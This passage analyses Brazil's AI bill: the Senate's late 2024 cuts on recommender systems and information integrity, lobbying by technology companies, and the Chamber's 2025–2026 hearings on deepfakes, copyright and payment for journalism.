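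Two late changes in the plenary could still weaken the bill. Esperidião Amin objected that only the president may propose creating a government body, and joked that the SIA looked like the birth of Orwell's Big Brother. Gomes changed the clause to authorise the executive to create the system, so the government must still decide whether to do so. Amin also offered a list of uses that should not count as high-risk, including narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work for an assessment. He said the executive could adopt or ignore these suggestions. Gomes accepted them from the floor and asked his staff to work them into the text.

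### Recommender systems leave the list

Until December the high-risk list included systems that internet services use to automatically curate, recommend and distribute content, such as those behind the feeds of YouTube, X and TikTok. Their inclusion was the technology companies' main concern, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024).

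Gomes removed the entry on 5 December, calling it "excessively generic" and saying that its imprecision could harm free expression. Those objections might have justified rewriting it, but he also rejected a narrower amendment covering large-scale distribution of content by services that minors can use or that affect their rights. He said Article 13 already protected minors. The clause he was referring to prohibits systems for making or spreading child sexual abuse material, which is a different problem from what a feed recommends to a teenager.

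He also accepted a new Article 77, proposed by Marcos Rogério, which allows only "specific legislation" to regulate the circulation of online content in ways that could affect free expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts. The article therefore restricts the power to add new high-risk uses in the area where campaigners most wanted to use that power.

Under the text of 28 November, a social network planning a feed that ranks videos by how long each user is likely to watch would have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before launch and publish its conclusions. It would also have needed safeguards against discriminatory bias and, in most cases, human supervision. A user whose feed filled with extreme dieting videos could have asked why, challenged the recommendations and requested a human review.

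Under the text the Senate passed, the company may assess the feed's risk level but does not have to, and it need not carry out the full impact assessment. Its users can still find out that an automated system chooses their videos, rely on data protection law and complain of discrimination. The ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities could also apply, although someone might have to prove that the company intended the harm. If serious problems appeared later and the regulator tried to classify the feed as high-risk, the company could argue that Article 77 reserves that decision for Congress.

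The old rule was hard to apply in practice because a large network makes an enormous number of recommendations every day and could hardly offer human review of each one. But the Senate removed both the impact assessment and the individual rights for feeds, when it could have kept the assessment and limited the rights.

The Senate never voted separately on removing recommender systems from the high-risk list. On 5 December Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said his side would contest Marcos Rogério's two amendments on the floor, but on 10 December the parties agreed to withdraw all their requests for separate votes. According to that day's Senate transcript, Gomes rejected an amendment that would have restored recommender systems to the list. Costa said he would have liked social networks to count as high-risk, but he voted for the bill, mainly because it protected copyright.

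### What remains of information integrity

The bill describes information integrity as the result of an environment that makes reliable, diverse and accurate information available in time to promote free expression. Accounts conflict on whether the Senate removed this principle. Marcos Rogério told the committee that the passage he objected to was gone, while Randolfe told reporters that the principle remained.

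The transcripts show that Randolfe was right about the principle. The passage Marcos Rogério read aloud, about protecting the "reliability, precision and consistency" of information, remained in Article 2 as one of the bill's foundations. Article 4 still defined the principle, and a clause on reporting serious security incidents still referred to it. On 10 December Gomes rejected one amendment that would have deleted every mention of the principle and another that would have restored what he had cut.

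He had cut rules with more practical force. Article 15 had let regulators consider risks to information integrity, free expression, democracy and political pluralism when identifying new high-risk systems. Article 31 had required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those to fundamental rights and the environment, before selling a system, so its removal affected much more than disinformation. Article 30 still imposes some duties on general-purpose and generative systems that pose systemic risks.

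André Fernandes, whose institute belongs to the coalition, told Brasil de Fato that the cuts weakened the bill but might have little effect, because information integrity was still one of the bill's foundations. This seems too optimistic, because a foundation can help a court or regulator interpret other rules but does not require a developer to test a product before release.

### The evidence of lobbying

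Technology companies had considerable resources for influencing the bill. Meta employs at least 19 people in Brazil to deal with government and public policy, and Google, including YouTube, employs 13, according to Agência Pública's *The Block Party* (2025). In 2023 the companies fought the platform bill largely under their own names. Núcleo found that on the AI bill they worked more through trade associations, law firms and established lobby groups.

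The most suggestive evidence of industry influence involves a March 2024 trip to Washington, where a delegation including Brazilian senators met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Two of the senators later submitted dozens of amendments that would have weakened the bill, some identically worded, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*. The identical wording suggests a common source but does not identify the author, and senators sometimes copy each other.

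People in the Senate told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators. Núcleo then asked for the names of visitors during the committee's final meetings, from 3 to 5 December. The Senate refused, citing the data protection law, although the Chamber answers similar requests. There is good evidence that companies sought the removal of recommender systems and that particular senators proposed it, but no public document shows that a company wrote the amendments.

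Industry did not get everything it asked for either. Besides rejecting the closed list, Gomes rejected an amendment that would have given employers' confederations seats in the SIA. He said the system was for coordinating public bodies. The development ministry said the Senate had not fully accepted CNI's proposals. By 5 December, however, Gomes was thanking CNI for indicating that it agreed with the text.

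Technology companies also lost the main dispute over copyright. ABES, the software companies' association, joined a statement warning that the copyright rules could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible. Gomes adjusted the chapter but kept its central rules. Developers must pay for the protected works they use and publish a summary of them, and rights holders can object to some uses. Research organisations, libraries and similar bodies are exempt when they have lawful access to the works, have no commercial purpose and use no more than they need.

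On this issue, the companies faced organised opponents whom senators of different parties wanted to please. Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso, Fernanda Torres and dozens of other artists signed a letter supporting the text. Costa asked colleagues whether they really wanted to vote against gospel singers and country musicians. No comparable group defended keeping recommender systems in the bill, and the campaign to remove them could appeal to fears of censorship.

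### The charge of censorship

Marcos Rogério asked the committee who would decide which information was reliable or precise. He thought the wording invited the government to set up a "ministry of truth". His written case for Article 77, *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* (2024), relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires restrictions on expression to be set out in law, have a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. He concluded that regulators should not make such restrictions through lower-level rules.

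In the plenary, Eduardo Girão argued that even after the cuts, the bill defined high risk so vaguely that a government could use it to intervene in online content, which he called a form of "disguised censorship". He also complained that the bill was being rushed and asked for a debate with eleven organisations, nearly all of them business associations, including CNI. Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate president, refused, citing 12 hearings held by the committee of jurists, 14 by the CTIA and a plenary debate in June.

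Carlos Viana, who chaired the CTIA, replied that the bill contained "not a line" restricting what people could post. It placed responsibilities on those who create AI tools. But he had suspended the committee's work so that Gomes could remove the disputed rules for social networks, because he shared the opposition's doubts about them. Costa defended information integrity by saying that it concerned whether an AI system gives its users trustworthy answers, and had nothing to do with policing those who spread false news.

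The opposition had a point about vagueness. Rafael Zanatta, who supported the bill, told Núcleo that specialists did not agree on what information integrity meant, and Article 15 would have let a regulator use the term to extend the high-risk list. The charge of censorship is much less convincing, because the deleted rules required companies to study and reduce risks, and high-risk status would not have required a platform to remove anyone's post. A badly designed duty might still have encouraged cautious companies to suppress lawful speech, so there was reason to define the duty carefully.

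The covenant does not clearly require Article 77 either. The AI bill would itself be a law, so Congress could have met the legality requirement by writing precise rules into it. Article 77 leaves the matter to a later bill, and Congress's previous attempt at such a law, the platform bill, had collapsed the year before.

### How allies judged the result

Intervozes is not known to have made its own statement on the lobbying or the Senate's final text. The coalition it belongs to published a note on 29 November warning of setbacks and threats in the bill. But on 5 December Gomes named the coalition among the organisations supporting his work and the text, alongside the banks' federation Febraban and the São Paulo industry federation FIESP.

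The sharpest criticism came from people with links to Intervozes who were speaking for other organisations. Valente and Martins signed their article as members of Diracom. Bia Barbosa, a former member of Intervozes speaking for the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF), told Núcleo that information integrity meant making AI systems more reliable and did not require platforms to moderate individual posts. RSF called the big technology companies' interference "concerning" and said pressure from them and far-right parties had led to the exclusion of moderation and recommendation systems.

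Data Privacy Brasil was more favourable. Its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial*, published on 3 December 2024, backed the November report despite "setbacks" for workers, whom the Constitution promises to protect against automation. The organisation also warned that industry wanted to delete the copyright chapter, exempt more stages of development from impact assessments, and remove the rule on recommender systems.

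Industry got the last of these two days later. Zanatta and Rielli still welcomed the committee's text "very positively" and urged both houses to pass it without further setbacks. They compared it with the law much of the private sector had wanted in 2021 and 2022, a set of general principles with no rules graded by risk. By that standard the campaign had won much, including banned uses, rights for affected people and a list that regulators could extend. Valente and Martins had instead judged the November text by how many systems its rules would cover.

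The Senate passed the bill on 10 December without recording individual votes. Senators Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Cleitinho declared their opposition, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara*.

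## The Chamber of Deputies debate, 2025 and 2026

The Chamber's Special Committee first met on 20 May 2025, more than five months after the Senate vote. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, gave it 33 full members and 33 alternates, plus one full and one alternate seat to rotate among parties otherwise left out, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025). Luísa Canziani of the PSD, a centrist party, chaired the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro was its rapporteur. Canziani told Congresso em Foco (2025) that the Chamber wanted a more technical and plural debate, involving developers and business representatives.

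### How organisations reach the committee

A special committee replaces the several permanent committees that would otherwise examine a bill in turn. Congresso em Foco reported that it normally has the equivalent of 40 plenary sessions to hear experts and interested groups, and that the Chamber can extend this period. The rapporteur then writes a report with a new text, the members debate and vote on it, and the bill goes to the full Chamber. Comissão Especial's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled the hearings for June to September, Ribeiro's report for no later than 25 November, and the committee vote for before the end of the year.

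Guests can speak at a hearing only if a deputy names them in a request and the committee approves it. Deputies had filed 29 such requests by 28 May 2025. Four named the industry confederation CNI, and none named Intervozes. In some of the later requests, deputies asked to add civil-society guests to panels that had already been proposed. Three of these requests named Paula Guedes of ARTIGO 19, and another named Veridiana Alimonti, a former member of Intervozes who now works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group.

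Organisations can also send the committee written proposals, as Coalizão Direitos na Rede did in August 2025 with its papers on rights and risk. They can sign joint letters, meet deputies privately or argue their case in the press. Intervozes has used all these methods in other campaigns, but its only documented role on the AI bill in the Chamber is within the coalition. There is no known letter to the committee signed by Intervozes, meeting with its members or press article in the collective's name. Private meetings often leave no public record, so the lack of evidence is less conclusive for them than for hearings, which the Chamber transcribes.

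### Who spoke at the hearings

The main study of the hearings is *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025), from Data Privacy Brasil, which belongs to the coalition and had a speaker at one of the hearings. It covers eleven hearings with outside guests, held between 10 June and 30 September 2025. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça watched the sessions, summarised the speeches, checked them against official records from July onwards and sorted the speakers into four sectors. The private sector had the largest share of speakers (33.1%), followed by government (27.7%), civil society (21.6%) and the technical and scientific community (15%).

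These figures are averages of the percentages at each hearing, so a session with five guests counts as much as one with eight. They add up to only 97.4% because the last figure, for the technical and scientific community, is wrong. The study's own tables give an average of 17.6%.

The classification of organisations matters more. Rodrigues and colleagues say they treated non-profit associations made up only of companies as private, but they put Pró-Música, which represents record labels, and SNEL, which represents book publishers, under civil society. They list Conexis, the telephone companies' association, as private in one table and civil society in another. They also counted two think tanks, Reglab and the free-market Instituto Millenium, as civil society. They had less basis for classifying these two, and they acknowledged that critics dispute how some groups describe themselves.

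The study also leaves out a hearing on 10 September about generative AI, copyright and information integrity, the subjects closest to Intervozes' work. Five of the hearing's seven speakers came from organisations that would probably count as civil society under the study's categories. The table below shows the number of people named in the study's hearing tables, with the three business associations moved to the private sector and the missing session added.

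| Sector | Published share | Speakers named | After moving three associations | With 10 September added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 33.1% | 24 | 27 | 27 (35%) |
| Government | 27.7% | 21 | 21 | 22 (28%) |
| Civil society | 21.6% | 14 | 11 | 16 (21%) |
| Technical and scientific | 15% | 12 | 12 | 13 (17%) |

The two corrections nearly cancel out, leaving civil society with about a fifth of the speakers. But its place in the debate was narrower than that share suggests, as six of the 14 speakers in the study's civil-society column appeared at the two copyright hearings, mostly for rights holders. Four hearings had no civil-society speaker: one on competitiveness, two on infrastructure and the last one on public services.

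Intervozes had no speaker at any of the twelve hearings, but the coalition's views reached the committee through Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil and Guedes, who had represented the coalition's AI working group at a panel the year before. Bia Barbosa, the former Intervozes member, spoke on 10 September, again for Reporters Without Borders (RSF). She thanked Orlando Silva, the former rapporteur of the platform bill, for requesting the session and including RSF.

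Regional seminars followed in October and November. Canziani said they would look at successful uses of AI in Brazil, which left less room for arguments about the bill's wording. *Informação Técnica*, by Carneiro and Fernandes, records that the committee held one in Fortaleza on 24 November, the day before Ribeiro's report was due. Rodrigues and colleagues did not study the seminars, so their list does not show whether Intervozes took part in any.

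### Keeping platforms out of the bill

The Senate had kept information integrity among the bill's founding principles but removed most of the rules that gave it effect. On 10 September João Brant, the secretary for digital policy in the president's communications office, asked the committee to keep the principle. According to the Câmara dos Deputados transcript, he said the United Nations, the OECD and the G20 had all adopted the idea. He wanted the bill not to address disinformation, as the Senate had decided. He also wanted it to cover only issues specific to AI and leave others to other bills, a concern he said Canziani and Ribeiro shared.

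Barbosa asked the committee to keep the principle, to classify AI systems that give people access to news and information as high-risk, and to delete Article 77, which leaves rules on content moderation and recommendation to a separate law. She argued that AI already determines much of what people read, since social networks use it to rank and filter posts for each user. Because the networks' business depends on keeping people engaged, she said, users can end up with fewer and less varied sources even when nothing they see is false.

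Nobody spoke for the large platforms that day. Pedro Uczai of the Workers' Party said it was hard to discuss AI without getting into the regulation of social networks, and suggested dealing with AI first. Ribeiro said search engines fell partly outside the bill's area. He also wanted connected technologies to follow the same rules, so that a law on AI and a later law on networks would not contradict each other. When he listed Barbosa's requests, he called Article 77 the "Big Tech amendment" but did not promise to remove it.

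The two subjects are hard to separate as neatly as Brant and the deputies hoped, because a recommender system is an AI system. If the bill leaves out recommender systems, it will cover a small company's recruitment software but impose few duties on some of the most widely used AI in the country. Barbosa pointed out that recommender systems classified as high-risk could keep running and would only need stronger measures to reduce harm.

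RSF also wanted reliable sources to be more visible, which is harder to defend because somebody would have to decide which outlets qualify. The opposition's fear of a "ministry of truth" is a stronger objection to such a rule than it was to impact assessments. An independent body with published criteria might reduce the danger, but the AI bill does not create one for the media.

Intervozes is not known to have issued its own statement on Article 77, the prominence of reliable sources or keeping platforms out of the bill.

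### Deepfakes

There was more agreement about deepfakes, which are realistic false images, audio or video made with AI. Brant said fraud was the most common problem. Citing surveys he did not name, he said roughly half of Brazilians had lost money or been targeted online, or had relatives who had. Scammers have used the faces of the television presenter Pedro Bial, the doctor Drauzio Varella and politicians of the left and right. Barbosa cited a series of fake videos in which the newsreader William Bonner appeared to support local council candidates.

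Brant considered the bill's present rules insufficient. He brought preliminary suggestions from a group of about 20 specialists, including Barbosa, that the presidency had set up. The suggestions would add protection for a person's image to the chapter on rights, strengthen the ban on AI-made child sexual abuse material, and prohibit intimate deepfakes made without consent. Labels on synthetic content would also record whether the person shown had agreed to it. Satire, parody and criticism would stay protected.

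The main disagreement was about who should be responsible for a criminal deepfake. Ribeiro thought that AI does not invent anything by itself, since a person always gives the command. Barbosa accepted that users should be responsible but said developers should be too, because they can build a system that refuses to make sexual images of children. Brant distinguished AI developers from social networks because a network may not know how somebody made a video, whereas a generator receives the request to make it.

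Brant's distinction is persuasive when the request is plainly criminal. It works less well for fraud, because the same fake video of a famous doctor could be a joke or an advertisement for a useless medicine, depending on how someone later uses it. A developer facing liability for every misuse might block all images of public figures, including the parody that Brant wanted to protect. A duty to take reasonable precautions would avoid some of this blocking, and it resembles the clause on prohibited uses that the coalition wants to keep.

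Ribeiro also asked whether people should have to identify themselves before uploading content, perhaps by scanning their faces as they do to enter apartment buildings. He stressed that he was not proposing this for his text. The coalition had opposed compulsory identification in the platform bill. Intervozes has no known position on the deepfake proposals.

### Copyright and payment for journalism

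Rights holders mostly liked the copyright rules in the text the Chamber started from, chiefly the duties to disclose protected works (Article 62) and to pay for them (Article 65). Rodrigues and colleagues describe the dispute over these rules as one of the most heated of the hearings. Publishers and artists wanted to keep payment for training. Most technology companies replied that they could not license everything in advance and proposed an electronic opt-out, with any payment tied to commercial use rather than training.

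Sérgio Branco of the research institute ITS Rio set out a middle position on 10 September. He would allow text and data mining freely, but require a licence when owners opt out or keep their work behind a paywall. His main worry was that if Brazil charged too much, companies would train their models elsewhere, leaving Brazil without the payments or the industry. Under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, authors who object to a use in another country must rely on that country's law, so developers could train abroad without paying.

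Brant replied that companies could move their training abroad under an opt-out as well. They could, but an opt-out would cost them less and so give them less reason to leave. His argument about bargaining power was stronger. He said European rights holders reported that the opt-out there had not worked, and gave the example of the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, which was suing OpenAI. By his account, OpenAI stopped answering the newspaper's emails about a deal but kept collecting its articles, visiting the site 45,000 times a month despite the paywall. OpenAI had no speaker at that session.

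Journalism has a further problem, because copyright protects how a reporter writes a story but not the facts in it. Antônio Paulo Santos of Fenaj, the national federation of journalists, told the committee that Brazilian journalism had lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, a fall of 18%. That decline began well before generative AI, so it is better evidence of how weak newsrooms already were than of what AI has done to them. Carla Egydio of Ajor, an association of 155 digital news outlets, gave more direct evidence. Search engines now answer questions with summaries, and she cited international research in which around 40% of people clicked on none of the links.

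Diogo Cortiz, a researcher at the Catholic university PUC-SP, explained why the Senate's text might not help with this. A developer can list the material it collected to train a model. But many AI systems also search the web when a user asks a question, and nobody can list in advance what they will find.

Suppose a local news site publishes an investigation into a city contract, and the next day a resident asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot finds the article, extracts the facts and summarizes them, and the resident never visits the site. The developer trained the model months earlier, so the article does not appear in its list of training material under Article 62. Article 65 covers mining, training and development, and the developer could argue that answering a question is none of these. The site might therefore receive no payment for a summary that the resident read instead of the article.

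Paying for use could close that gap. It would also weaken the incentive to train models abroad if the duty to pay applied to every system offered in Brazil. Cortiz mentioned ProRata, a company whose chatbot estimates how much of an answer came from each source it consulted. He said such estimates were possible for live searches but very hard for what a model had learned in training. Egydio said other countries were considering separate payments for training and for results. Ribeiro admitted he did not know how to deal with search engines.

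The debate also covered who would receive the money. Ribeiro feared that companies would license only famous works and those of large producers, leaving small producers out. Egydio wanted collective negotiation for the same reason, and said Eduardo Gomes had tried to provide for it in the Senate. She was also open to a public library of diverse Brazilian content for small developers. Victor Drummond, whose association Interartis represents 3,000 actors, wanted collecting societies to distribute compensation to performers. Branco noted that under Article 65, the money would go to rights holders, who are often not the authors. A newspaper, for example, could collect the money without passing any of it on to its reporters.

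Intervozes had raised several of these problems in 2020, when it opposed the payment clause in the platform bill. It objected then that journalists had not asked for payment, but this no longer applies to AI because Fenaj now demands payment. Collective negotiation could address its concern that large outlets would have an advantage, provided that small outlets had a real say.

It is not known whether Intervozes has changed its position, since no text of its own on the AI bill's copyright chapter has been found. In a leaflet before the Senate vote, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) praised the draft for requiring payment and consent when developers train AI on artists' work. That passage does not discuss how news outlets should share payments, so it does not answer the question Intervozes raised in 2020.

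### Waiting for the rapporteur's text

The committee did not keep to its timetable. In December 2025 the coalition demanded to see Ribeiro's text. The hearings had been about the Senate's version. Ribeiro often described his doubts in public, but he had told the September audience that his remarks did not commit him to anything. Campaigners needed the draft to object to particular wording, preferably before party leaders had agreed on it.

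On 9 June 2026 Motta said the Chamber was still preparing its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). Talking first made practical sense because the bill began in the Senate. If the Chamber amends it, it goes back to the senators, who can reject the changes. But an agreement between the leaders of both houses would leave outside groups little chance to influence the text once it appeared.

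In July Congress put off the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described the result as a regulatory vacuum for companies, which still had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI during the campaign. People affected by AI systems had to rely on existing data protection and consumer law for longer.

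In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill includes transparency duties, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. These provisions resemble several of the coalition's demands, but a consumer law would not necessarily help someone whom the police or a public agency had misidentified.

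On 3 August the Social Communication Council, which advises Congress on media policy, held a debate on the AI bill. The debate again covered whether AI companies should pay journalists and other producers for the material their tools use, as Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026) reports. The experts and government representatives wanted to protect journalism and copyright without preventing innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Almost everyone at the 2025 hearings could have accepted that aim, but it left open whether payment should depend on training or use, and how small outlets would get a share. Intervozes is not known to have contributed to this debate.

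By 1 October the AI bill had 37 other proposals attached to it and was still under discussion in the Chamber, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In early December the Chamber passed a separate bill on large technology companies, which now goes to the Senate. Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, reports that this bill aims to increase competition and stop large platforms from favouring their own products.

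As of early December 2026, the Chamber is not known to have voted on the AI bill, so the Senate's text of December 2024 is the latest version that either house has approved. The Chamber's temporary committees expire at the end of each legislature. If the Special Committee does not finish before a new Chamber takes office in February 2027, the new Chamber will have to appoint another committee or take the bill straight to the floor.
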